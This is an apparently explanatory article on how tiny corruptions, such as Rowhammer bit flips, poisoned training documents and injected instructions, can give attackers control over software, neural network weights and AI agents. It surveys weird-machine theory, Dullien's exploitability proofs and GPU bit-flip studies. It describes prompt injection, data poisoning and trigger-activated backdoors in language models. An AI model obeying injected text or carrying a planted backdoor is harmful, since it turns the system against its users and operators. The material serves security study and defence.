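# Small corruptions with outsized control in neural networks and agent pipelines

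## What counts as a small corruption, and what counts as control?

An attacker can sometimes gain a great deal of power over a computer system through a very small change, such as one binary digit in memory or one stray character in a web form. Most such changes do nothing or crash a program, but a few let the attacker take control of the machine. Researchers now study whether AI systems have the same weakness, and whether a few altered digits in a model, a few documents in its training data or one sentence in an email can let an outsider control what the system does. The answers depend on what "small" and "control" mean, and a well-documented case from ordinary computing helps to define both.

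### Rowhammer

A computer's working memory, or DRAM, stores each bit (a 0 or 1) as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, neighbouring cells began to disturb one another. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, enough charge can leak into or out of cells in neighbouring rows to change their bits. Such a change is a *bit flip*, and engineers call the fault Rowhammer. The program never writes to the row that changes and may not have permission to read it.

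*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the group's 2014 study, the first in the academic literature to expose the problem. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023) reports that more than 80% of the memory modules the group tested, from the three major manufacturers, had the fault. One conference rejected the study in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the next one voted against it. Industry had some awareness of the problem by 2012, but most people who knew of it saw it as a reliability problem.

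Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two working attacks on the blog of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In the more serious one, a Linux program with no special rights caused a bit to flip in a page table, where the operating system records which parts of physical memory a program may use. The altered entry gave the program write access to one of its own page tables. The program could then give itself access to the rest of memory, including that of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls all other programs. Of the 29 laptops they tested for the underlying fault, 15 showed bit flips, though they warned that the sample was too small to be representative.

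This surprised people because the flips looked random, which made an attack that depends on them seem impractical, according to the abstract of a conference talk later that year, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (Seaborn and Flake, 2015). Halvar Flake is Dullien's pseudonym. But a cell that has flipped once tends to flip again, so an attacker can learn beforehand which flips to expect. The result also broke an assumption behind many layers of software security, that memory changes only when something writes to it.

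Seaborn and Dullien point out that professional exploit writers already knew bit flips could be dangerous. In 2003, Govindavajhala and Appel had shown how to use random bit flips to escape from a Java virtual machine, software that confines untrusted programs. The new finding in 2015 was that an unprivileged program could cause the useful flip itself, on laptops that people already owned.

Newer memory still has the fault. Manufacturers built defences into the next generation, DDR4, and advertised it as free of Rowhammer, but researchers got past those defences in 2020, as Mutlu describes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* reports a full takeover of a standard desktop computer with the newer DDR5 memory. A sturdier fix, which counts the activations of every row, has become an industry standard, but the DDR5 systems in use when Google wrote did not support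 it. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) lists several attacks from 2025 and 2026 on the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models.

The rest of this section uses three terms from this kind of work. A *primitive* is the smallest change an attacker can make to a system's state, here a single flip. *Escalation* is the series of steps by which a small change gives an attacker more control than the change itself does, here the steps from one table entry to all of memory. An *exploit* is a sequence of inputs that uses a flaw to break a security property of a system.

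### Models and agents

A neural network is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*. A large language model has billions of them. Each weight is stored in memory, commonly as 16 or fewer bits, so a bit flip can change a weight just as it can change a page table.

Training sets a model's weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions of the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in its training data. For the largest models, this data contains trillions of tokens, much of it collected from the public web, and no person has read more than a small fraction of it. This training produces a model that continues text. *Post-training*, a later round of training on worked examples and scored attempts, turns it into an assistant or agent.

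The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to work on as a single stream of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and post-training teaches the model to treat the parts differently, but this learned behavior can fail. In an ordinary model, nothing in the computation itself stops a sentence in a document from working as an instruction.

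An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. Software around the model checks the output for requests such as "search for this" or "send that message", carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model continues from. An error in an agent's output can therefore directly cause harm that a chatbot's can't, such as deleting a file.

### Three corruptions

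A *flipped weight bit* alters a finished model, usually while it is running. An attacker using Rowhammer needs to run a program on the same physical machine as the model, which can happen when cloud customers share hardware. Someone with write access to the stored weights could make the same change directly. The operator can remove a flip in working memory by reloading the model from a clean copy, but a flip in the stored file comes back with every reload.

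A *poisoned document* affects the model much earlier, during training. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen material in a model's training data. Anyone who can publish a web page that a developer's crawler collects can attempt it. A supplier of post-training data could too, and their documents would be mixed with fewer others. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers or the model's weights. Training on the poisoned text changes the weights, and every copy of the model then includes those changes.

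An *injected instruction* arrives last, when the model is already in use. *Prompt injection* is text that a model was meant to read as data but follows as an instruction. Anyone who writes something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, can try it. It doesn't change the weights, and its effect lasts as long as the text remains in the model's context, or longer if the agent copies it into notes that it will read again.

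So the three require attackers with very different levels of access. Almost anyone can send an email, but very few people can run code on the same machine as a company's model.

### Four levels of control

Control comes in degrees, and the useful thing to ask of any attack is what the attacker gets to decide, and when.

1. *Disruption.* The system gets worse or stops, and the attacker does not choose how. A program crashes, or a model produces nonsense.
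2. *A chosen error.* The attacker settles on a particular wrong result in advance, such as the wrong label for one image, and gets that result and no other.
3. *Behaviour switched on by a trigger.* The system works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker planted. This is a *backdoor*. The attacker can choose the moment later on, but had to choose the behaviour beforehand.
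4. *Open-ended control.* With the corruption in place, the attacker can keep sending new inputs and decide afresh each time what the system does, up to the limit of what it is able to do.

The page-table attack gave the attacker open-ended control. Mutlu also cites Rowhammer attacks that exploit the same hardware fault to ruin a machine-learning model's accuracy, which is disruption on this scale.

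The level of control an attacker gains does not measure harm, since disrupting a hospital's records may do far more damage than open-ended control of a toy. Researchers measure an attack's reliability separately, using the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. This rate means little without the level of control, because disrupting a system in 90% of trials is quite different from gaining open-ended control of it in 90% of trials.

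### Why size and control need separate measures

A bigger corruption does not necessarily give more control. Seaborn and Dullien's other attack broke out of Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted code inside a restricted environment, by flipping bits in a short sequence of machine instructions. Their exploit could use 13% of the possible flips in that sequence, though they thought more work would raise the figure. Each possible flip, usable or not, changes exactly one bit. An attacker who replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers would make the largest corruption possible but achieve only disruption.

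A little arithmetic shows how wide the gap can be. Take a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each. It has 128 billion bits, so an attacker who flips one of them is choosing among 128 billion altered models. The information in that choice is

log₂(1.28 × 10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits,

which is less than five characters of plain text. Nobody can fit a plan of action into 37 bits. If one flip did lead to open-ended control, nearly all of that control would have to come from somewhere else: from machinery already in the system, and from inputs the attacker sends afterwards. In the page-table attack it came from the operating system's own way of handing out memory, which went on working as designed with one wrong entry in it.

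The sizes of different corruptions are hard to compare because bits, documents and sentences have no common unit. The same corruption can also seem large as a count and small as a share. A hundred poisoned pages, for example, are a lot to write but a tiny fraction of a training set with trillions of tokens. A small corruption can still be difficult to carry out, because finding the single bit that matters may take long preparation and detailed knowledge of the target.

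### Weird machines and LangSec

Exploit writers worked out where the extra control comes from before academic computer scientists did. In the 1990s the standard attack inserted the attacker's own code into a program. Attackers then found that the target already contained plenty of useful code fragments, and that carefully built input data could make it run them in an order the attacker chose. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) recounts this history and concludes that an exploit is a program. It runs on a *weird machine*, the unplanned computer that arises when a program keeps running from a state its designer never intended and the attacker's inputs act as instructions.

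The term "weird machine" is a little older than that article, which people often credit for it. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to a 2009 talk, and a slide in Bratus's 2010 lecture *Hacking & Computer Science* summarises the idea as "One intended machine, endless weird machines". On this view, a working exploit is a kind of mathematical proof that the target can perform a computation its owners believed impossible, because the exploit makes the target perform it. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that the programmer's original mistake is only one of many ways into the same unplanned machine, so fixing it leaves the others open. This is a generalisation from decades of exploits rather than a theorem, but the record since the 1990s gives it considerable support.

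Two of the article's co-authors, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, had begun in 2009 to build a theory of defence on similar ideas, which they called *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a companion article they wrote with colleagues, appeared in December 2011. It treats every input format as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of permitted strings, and every input handler as a machine that has to recognise the members of that set. The organisers of the LangSec workshop in May 2026 described all software that processes inputs as an interpreter and the inputs as its programs.

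Two rules follow from this, and the first is to keep input languages simple. Computer scientists rank languages by the power of the machine needed to recognise them. A fixed-length format needs only a machine with a small, finite memory. Nested brackets need a stack as well. The most complex formats can express any computation, and for those no general procedure can tell valid input from invalid. LangSec's advice is to stop at the *deterministic context-free* languages, roughly those that a simple machine with a stack can read without having to guess.

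Another reason to stop there is that two programs that exchange messages have to interpret them the same way, and beyond that class no general method can check that they do. Sassaman and colleagues give the example of certificates used to verify a website's identity. When a certificate contained several names, one widely used library reported only the first, while some browsers accepted the others too. An authority could therefore approve a certificate for a harmless site that a browser would then accept for a bank.

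The second rule is to recognise an input fully before acting on it. Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code that processes the data, a pattern known in LangSec as a "shotgun parser". By the time a check fails, earlier parts of the bad input have already changed the program's state.

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. They estimate that better input handling would have averted 35 of them, but they are LangSec advocates and judged each flaw with hindsight. They traced 13 flaws to scattered checks, 11 to code that went on processing invalid input, and none to an input language beyond the deterministic context-free class. The survey is therefore decent evidence for full recognition but offers little for simplicity,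 where the case rests mainly on the mathematics and on examples like the certificates.

Neither rule fits ordinary prose well. No grammar separates the emails an agent should accept from those it should refuse, and a language model does not finish checking a text before the text begins to affect its output. The rules also don't stop Rowhammer, for a different reason. The program that took over Linux in 2015 sent the kernel no malformed input that a better parser could have rejected. It read memory it was allowed to read, so often that it corrupted a previously valid table.

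## Why can one flipped bit break one program and leave another safe?

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Thomas Dullien compares two small programs that do the same job and differ only in how they arrange their data. An attacker who can flip one bit of memory can steal a secret from one program almost every time. Dullien proves that the same attacker gains next to nothing from the other.

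A proof like that needs an exact definition of an exploit, and exploit writers had never written one down. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) lists some of the definitions then in use, including "Magic" and "I recognize an exploit when I see it". Dartmouth's page on weird machines describes his paper as the most notable recent step towards a formal theory.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

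Dullien starts from the machine the programmer wanted. A *finite-state machine* is a set of states with rules that determine the next state and the output for each state and possible input. Because real computers have finite memory, a finite-state machine, though perhaps an enormous one, can describe what any real program ought to do. This is the *intended machine*, which has no bugs by definition and which hardly anyone writes down in full.

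The programmer only has a general-purpose computer, and writes a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. Dullien therefore treats all software as an emulator. A definition of "flaw" has to refer to a bug-free version of the program, because a flaw is a difference between what the program does and what that version would have done. Xu (2022), in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, points out that the imitation can fail when the developer writes the code, when the compiler translates it or when the hardware runs it. Rowhammer is a hardware failure.

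The state of the computer consists of the contents of every memory cell plus the program's current position in its code. Dullien sorts these states into three groups:

- A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same intended one, for example when the order of items in memory makes no difference.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through a planned step. Whatever input arrives, the computer always reaches the planned end of the step, and it outputs nothing before then.
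- A *weird* state is any other state.

The condition on transitory states is strict because these states are harmless only if the program always finishes the operation before anyone outside can observe or influence the result. For example, a program halfway through storing a password and a secret has the password in memory without the secret, which matches no state of the intended machine.

### Input as a form of programming

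A program that enters a weird state, one its author never planned for, usually keeps running. Nothing in the program detects the change, so it keeps applying routines written for sane states, and the result is usually another weird state.

Like the LangSec researchers, Dullien treats the inputs as a program. Each input makes the machine carry out a certain routine, so anyone who sends a series of inputs is choosing a series of operations. In ordinary use, every series leads to a state the designer planned, but once the machine is in a weird state, the same inputs can lead to states the designer never considered.

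Dullien then defines a weird machine as one whose instructions are the intended machine's routines, applied to weird states. It starts in the first weird state the attacker reaches and halts if it enters a sane or transitory state, because the program then goes back to imitating the intended machine.

Nobody designed this device for programming, and its instructions tend to be awkward. In an example from Dartmouth's synopsis of LangSec, a memory corruption copies a value to where the attacker wants it but also does unwanted damage, which later corruptions have to repair. The attacker must study the target to work out what each instruction does, and cannot know in advance which states the machine can reach.

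Dullien defines *exploitation* as a process with three steps. The attacker steers the program into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it from there into a weird state (instantiation), and then sends inputs that make the weird machine violate a *security property* (programming). A security property is a statement in the specification about inputs, outputs and states. Odd behaviour that violates no security property does not count as exploitation.

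Many academic papers instead evaluate an attack technique by showing that it is *Turing-complete*, meaning that it can carry out any computation, given enough memory. Dullien's 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, objects that JavaScript and font renderers are Turing-complete by design. Attackers care about which states of the target they can reach, rather than whether the technique is Turing-complete.

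### A server that stores secrets

The intended machine in Dullien's example is a small server that can store up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers. Each pair consists of a password *p* and a secret *s*, neither of which may be zero. When the server receives a pair, it stores it if the password is new and there is room. If the password matches a stored one, the server outputs the secret stored with it and deletes the stored pair. Otherwise it outputs 0.

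People should need the right password to get a secret. To make this exact, Dullien borrows the idea of a game from cryptography. The attacker sends the server as many inputs as they like. A defender then picks a password and a secret at random and stores them, after which the attacker sends more inputs. If the attacker sends *n* inputs in total, the chance that the server ever outputs the defender's secret must be no more than

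*n* / 2³².

There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords, so this is the chance of guessing correctly in *n* tries. Under the property, no method has a better chance than guessing.

Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program at any moment after the defender has stored the secret, flip one bit of their choice and let the program continue. The toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. The attacker can reach all but seven of them, which serve as *registers*, the small working stores inside a processor. The program's code is in a separate memory that the attacker can't change either. Real attackers can seldom choose both the bit and the moment, but Dullien made his attacker unrealistically strong on purpose, because a program that withstands this attacker also withstands any weaker one.

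He wrote two programs for the server. The *flat-array* version reserves 5,000 slots in a row, each with one cell for a password and one for a secret. To store a new pair, it searches from the beginning for the first empty slot. The *linked-list* version gives each pair a third cell for a *pointer*, which contains the memory address of another entry. One chain of pointers links the occupied entries and another links the free ones, so the program can find a free entry without searching. A computer scientist would probably prefer the linked list.

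### How the linked list fails

The attack on the linked list takes nine inputs and one bit flip. Before the flip, the attacker stores five pairs and withdraws two of them, and the defender stores the secret partway through. The server is still in a sane state after these steps. If the first cell after the registers is cell 0, one of the attacker's entries occupies cells 6 to 8 and the defender's entry occupies cells 9 to 11. Another of the attacker's entries contains a pointer to cell 6.

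The flip changes that pointer from 6 to 7. When the program follows it, it starts reading the next entry one cell too late:

| Cell | What the cell contains | How the program now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The attacker's secret | A password |
| 8 | The attacker's pointer | A secret |
| 9 | The defender's password | A pointer |

The attacker chose the number in cell 7, and now sends it as a password. The program finds a match, outputs the number in cell 8 and deletes the entry. To delete an entry, the program adds it to the chain of free entries by writing the address of the next free entry into the deleted entry's pointer cell. Here the program treats cell 9, which holds the defender's password, as the pointer cell. The next free entry starts at cell 12, so the program writes 12 over the password. The attacker then sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

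Nine inputs would succeed about twice in a billion attempts without the flip, and almost always with it. The program's own deletion routine causes the damage by replacing an unknown password with a known number. The flip itself reveals nothing and doesn't change the defender's entry. In the terms of the previous section, the flip is the primitive and the deletion is the escalation, because it turns a one-bit change into a 32-bit write over the only value that protected the secret.

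### Why the flat array holds

In the flat array, a cell's position alone determines its meaning. No cell contains an address, so a flip there can't make the program read a secret as a password. It can change the defender's password by one bit, but an attacker who didn't know the old password doesn't know the new one either.

This is the intuition, but the proof has to deal with the fact that some flips do produce weird states. Dullien shows that an attacker without the flip can imitate one who has it. If the ordinary attacker can obtain all the same outputs by sending a limited number of extra inputs, then the flip is worth no more than those inputs. He lists five things a flip can do:

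| Effect of the flip | Resulting state | How an attacker without the flip imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a stored password | Sane | Withdraws the pair and stores it under the changed password |
| Changes a stored secret | Sane | Withdraws the pair and stores it with the changed secret |
| Turns a password into 0, which marks the slot as empty | Sane | Withdraws the pair |
| Makes two stored passwords identical | Weird | Keeps the two secrets under different passwords and asks for them in the right order |
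| Turns a secret into 0 | Weird | Sends an invalid input, to which the server also answers 0 |

The imitator can withdraw a pair only if they know its password. If they don't, neither does the attacker with the flip, and the flip doesn't help that attacker learn the secret.

Neither of the two weird states helps the attacker. When two pairs share a password, the program outputs and deletes whichever comes first in the array, which returns the server to a sane state. To imitate this, the ordinary attacker needs a spare password that neither side ever sends. Such a password must exist, because an attack that used every possible password would be so long that the n / 2³² limit would no longer rule anything out.

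Most of the extra inputs are needed to get the changed pair into the right slot. The program puts each new pair in the first empty slot, so an imitator who wants to change the pair in slot 3,000 must first fill any empty slots before it with dummy pairs, then withdraw them afterwards. Filling the slots takes at most 4,999 inputs, and emptying them takes at most another 4,999. Withdrawing the target pair and storing the changed one takes two more, for a maximum of 10,000.

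The list of five leaves out flips in empty slots, but Dullien's slides cover them. If the flip hits the password cell, the slot appears to contain a pair whose secret is 0, so an attacker can get at most a 0 from it. If it hits the secret cell, the program still treats the slot as empty and eventually overwrites it.

This assumes that an empty slot contains only zeros. The code in the paper doesn't guarantee that, because it clears the password of a withdrawn pair but leaves the secret in memory. Flipping one bit in the empty password cell would let an attacker retrieve the old secret with a predictable password. Dullien's result still holds because the defender in his game never withdraws the secret. On a server whose users do withdraw their secrets, this would be a leak, though one more instruction to clear the secret would fix it.

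### How strong the guarantee is

An attacker with the flip who sends *n* inputs does no better than an ordinary attacker who sends *n* + 10,000. Their chance of getting the secret is therefore at most

(*n* + 10,000) / 2³².

The flip adds an advantage of at most 10,000 / 2³², or about 2.3 in a million. This upper bound comes from the method of proof, and the real advantage may well be smaller.

Dullien states his conclusion differently. He writes that the flip does not give an advantage of "even a single bit", by which he means that it can't double the attacker's odds from *n* / 2³² to *n* / 2³¹. The last inequality in the preprint doesn't establish this for every *n*. He supposes that an attacker with the flip has a success rate above *n* / 2³¹, and infers that the imitator's rate is above (*n* + 10,000) / 2³¹. But the imitator only matches the original attacker's success rate, and sends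 more inputs to do it. A contradiction with the ordinary limit follows only if

*n* / 2³¹ ≥ (*n* + 10,000) / 2³², which means *n* ≥ 10,000.

For shorter attacks, the proof does not rule out the odds doubling or rising much more, but they remain tiny. With nine inputs, they are at most about 2.3 in a million, compared with near certainty for the linked list, so the loose inequality makes little difference to the comparison between the two programs.

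Dullien's security proof for the flat-array program covers only a single bit flip. It relies on lemmas that list the reachable states. He doesn't prove these lemmas, and leaves readers to check them against the code. He also assumes that the program is secure when nobody corrupts its memory.

He exempted the registers for convenience, but the result depends on that exemption because the flat-array program keeps addresses in registers. An attacker who could flip a bit in a register could send one of their own passwords, wait for the program to find the matching slot, and then flip a bit in the slot's address. If they had arranged their pairs so that the changed address pointed to the defender's slot, the program would output the defender's secret. An attacker who could write a whole number into memory could get the secret even more easily, by replacing the defender's password with one they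 knew. So the array is secure against one flipped bit in main memory, but not against memory corruption in general.

Dullien also separates resistance to exploitation from correctness. A proof that a program is correct shows that no input can put it into a weird state, but faulty hardware still can. Even if neither of his programs had any software bugs, a flipped bit would still break the one that uses a linked list.

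### An objection to defining exploits by states

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, argue that Dullien's definition is both too broad and too narrow. Some C programs rely on details of memory layout that the language standard doesn't guarantee, yet work exactly as intended. Dullien's definition can classify their states as weird even though nothing bad happens. It also misses cases where a program moves between two sane states by a step that the intended machine doesn't have.

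The second criticism seems right. "Alice is logged in" and "the administrator is logged in" may both be legitimate states of a server, and a corruption that turns one into the other is an attack even if the server never enters a weird state. Three of the five flips in Dullien's list are unplanned steps between sane states. His proof handles them properly, but his definition of exploitation requires a weird state, so it would not cover an attack that used only these flips.

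Paykin and colleagues propose looking at behaviour instead. They compare a program's source code with the compiled version that runs. They define an exploit as an attack that makes the compiled version behave in a way the source program could not, whatever other source-language code surrounded it. One of their examples is a database query that should accept a user's number and return that user's record. If the compiled version accepts any text, an attacker can send text that the database treats as part of the command and get everyone's records.

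This approach misses some insecure designs, as they acknowledge. A program that stores its users' passwords without any protection has no exploit under their definition, because the original program already stores them that way. Dullien's framework has a similar limit, and his blog post excludes attacks that rely on missing authentication or on side channels such as timing. In both accounts, a system that does what its designer specified can't be exploited, however bad the specification is. For neural networks, it is unclear what the specification would be.

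### Why experts underestimate small corruptions

Dullien also mentions flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server. As with Rowhammer, much of the security and computer science community was convinced that attackers could do nothing useful with the corruption these flaws caused, until somebody exploited it.

He suggests this is because a vulnerability gives the attacker a computer that nobody has programmed before, with instructions that people can learn about only by experiment. Calling the vulnerability harmless means claiming that no program for that computer does anything bad, which is hard to justify. The claim also has to hold for every weird state the attacker could start from, and there are often many.

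The linked-list server shows that even a simple program can be exploitable. In his slides, Dullien conjectures that a linked list in the same memory as the flipped bit may be enough to let an attacker do anything, provided they can make the program add and remove entries. He proves this only for the server, but the conjecture fits his more general view that, given enough time to prepare an exploit, programs that resist exploitation are the exception.

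### Blocking a technique and detecting corruption

Many defences against exploits block one way of programming a weird machine but leave the machine in place. Dullien compares this to banning a single idiom in a programming language. Unless the idiom was indispensable, programmers lose only a little time finding another way to write the same thing. An attacker who works on the same target repeatedly has to find the workaround only once, because it can go into a library for reuse. Dullien has similar doubts about adding ever more randomness to a program's memory layout, at least while attackers can still find ways to read the memory. The commentary in Communications of the ACM takes much the same view, arguing that no set of separate countermeasures will be enough without a theory of how the different levels of a system interact.

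Dullien prefers defences that detect corruption and quickly stop the program, whatever the attacker meant to do next. His example is the *stack cookie*, a check value stored in memory near the address a function will return to. If the value has changed when the function finishes, the program halts. A stack cookie catches only an overwrite that runs through the cookie on its way to the return address.

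Each entry in the linked-list server is three cells long, so entries begin at cells 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on. Flipping one bit of an address changes it by a power of two, which is never divisible by three, so a flipped pointer never lands on the start of another entry. If the program checked that each address was divisible by three before following it, it would catch the change from 6 to 7 and every other flip that turned one entry's address into a different address. It could still miss a flip in the marker that ends the list.

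Dullien leaves open which data structures can resist which corruptions, and how much speed they lose by doing so. In his example, the safer program is slower because it may have to search through all 5,000 slots to handle a single input.

### Attacks that leave control flow intact

A program's *control flow* is the order in which it carries out its instructions. Many well-known exploits hijack it, for instance by overwriting the address a function returns to, and much defensive work goes into *control-flow integrity*, which halts a program that makes a jump its code doesn't allow. No such check would catch the attack on the linked list, because the program leaked the secret while executing only its own instructions, in an order its code allowed.

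Dullien thinks attackers hijack control flow mainly because it's convenient. It lets them program the processor, which has well-documented instructions, instead of the awkward weird machine. If a defence blocks this, attackers can still use the weird machine.

Evidence for this in real software existed long before his paper. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) attacked several widely used kinds of internet server by corrupting only ordinary data. One was a file server that kept the logged-in user's identity number in memory. For a particular operation, the server briefly took on full administrator rights, then used that number to return to the user's rights. The researchers changed the number to 0, which is the administrator's, so the server kept administrator rights after the operation and an ordinary user could read and replace any file on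 the machine.

"Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats" identifies four kinds of data worth attacking: configuration settings, user identities, input that the program has already checked, and values the program uses to make decisions. The last kind is especially relevant to bit flips because, however many steps a login procedure has, the program ends up acting on a single yes-or-no value. In every case the researchers demonstrated, the attacker gained as much as by hijacking control flow through the same bug. The study shows that such attacks are practical, but not how common the opportunities are, because the researchers needed detailed knowledge of each program and chose open-source servers with well-documented flaws.

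Ten years later, in *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues tested the strongest control-flow integrity possible without a record of earlier jumps. Their idealised defence permits a jump only if some legitimate run of the program makes that jump, which is stricter than anything they knew how to build. The attacker had one opportunity to write anything to memory, a far larger corruption than one flipped bit. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they examined. Adding a *shadow stack*, a protected record of where each function should return, prevented attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the six.

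Carlini and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of scoring these defences by the average share of jump targets they eliminate. In a program with 10 megabytes of code, a defence that eliminates 99% of the targets still leaves about 100,000, and an attacker may need only a few.

Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, and the survey *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* both describe attacks on data as a threat that is still not adequately addressed. The hardest cases are what Carlini and colleagues call data-only attacks, in which the program executes the same instructions in the same order as in some legitimate run, so a monitor that watches only control flow can't tell the two runs apart.

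## What can a few flipped bits do to a neural network?

A neural network's weights are data, and the program that runs the network executes much the same instructions whatever values the weights have. Changing a weight is therefore a data-only attack. How much the attacker gains depends heavily on which bit changes.

### Why some bits matter more than others

Most models store their weights as *floating-point* numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. A group of *exponent* bits holds a power of two, which sets the number's rough size, and the remaining *fraction* bits fill in the detail. In the 16-bit format called FP16, which has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, an ordinary number equals

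± 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *f* / 1,024),

where *e* and *f* are the whole numbers that the exponent and fraction bits spell out. The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The 32-bit format works the same way with eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits.

| Format | Bit that flips | Before | After |
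|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Top exponent bit | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Sign bit | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.500488 |
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 0.5 | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 | About 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer | Top bit | 3 | −125 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 3 | 2 |

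In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes the value by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it by about 3 × 10⁴⁵ times as much.

Most trained weights are well below 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536 in FP16. If the weight's magnitude is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip instead sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), which marks an undefined result. For example, 1 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so the program may stop with an error or produce nonsense.

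Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format, so flipping the top exponent bit again turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Operators often compress a model further by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer and multiplying it by a scale shared across a group of weights. The scale matches the group's largest weight to 127. If that weight is 0.635, one step is worth 0.005, and the flip from 3 to −125 changes a weight from 0.015 to −0.625. The change is large, but the new weight is no larger in magnitude than weights already in the group. Storing weights as integers therefore rules out the enormous values that floating point allows.

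A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. If a bit flip changes a weight by Δ*w* and the number it multiplies is *x*, the layer's output changes by Δ*w* × *x*, and that error feeds into many calculations in later layers. A flip can do great damage if Δ*w* is enormous, or if Δ*w* is modest but *x* is unusually large or later layers are very sensitive to the error.

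### Single weights on which a whole model depends

Researchers had evidence of the second kind of damage before anyone showed that one flip could ruin a large language model. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), resetting one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion parameters to its initial value raised the model's perplexity from about 5.9 to about 83,000. Guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the model's predictions had become worse than uniform guessing. Changing the parameter at the same position in a different layer had no effect on the output.

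In 2024, Yu and colleagues named such parameters *super weights*. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set the ones Yu's team had listed for five models to zero, which raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell much less, from 73% to 61%, so the apparent damage depends a good deal on the test.

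Zeroing weights picked only for their size had no measurable effect in five other models. The paper attributes the phenomenon to unusually large signals inside particular model families, that is, to a large *x*. Reversing a weight's sign takes one bit flip and changes the weight twice as much as setting it to zero, so a single flip could very likely do comparable damage.

### Flips in real graphics memory

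In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight flips.

They tested four of these flips on five image-recognition models with FP16 weights. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one alone could ruin a model's accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used image model, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with the other. These models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. The other two flips hit fraction bits, and neither lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

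Each figure is the worst result from 50 attempts, each flipping a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight. The 50 attempts took about half an hour. For one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough, on average, to find a weight whose corruption removed more than 99% of the accuracy. An attacker who flips the right bit therefore hardly has to choose the weight.

The attack only disrupted models, and it needed favourable conditions. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and its error-correcting memory was off, as some cloud customers leave it. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the available flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight.

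The same hardware fault gives far more control when the flip lands outside the weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in an A6000's page tables, again with error correction off. This let a program with no special rights access all of the card's memory and then take full control of the computer. The program could copy a language model's weights, and it cut image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by changing one branch in a shared code library.

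This fits the comparison between Dullien's two servers. A corrupted page table can direct a program to the wrong part of memory because it contains addresses, whereas a corrupted weight can't because it contains only a quantity. An attacker who can corrupt page tables therefore has little reason to search for a critical weight.

### One flip in a language model

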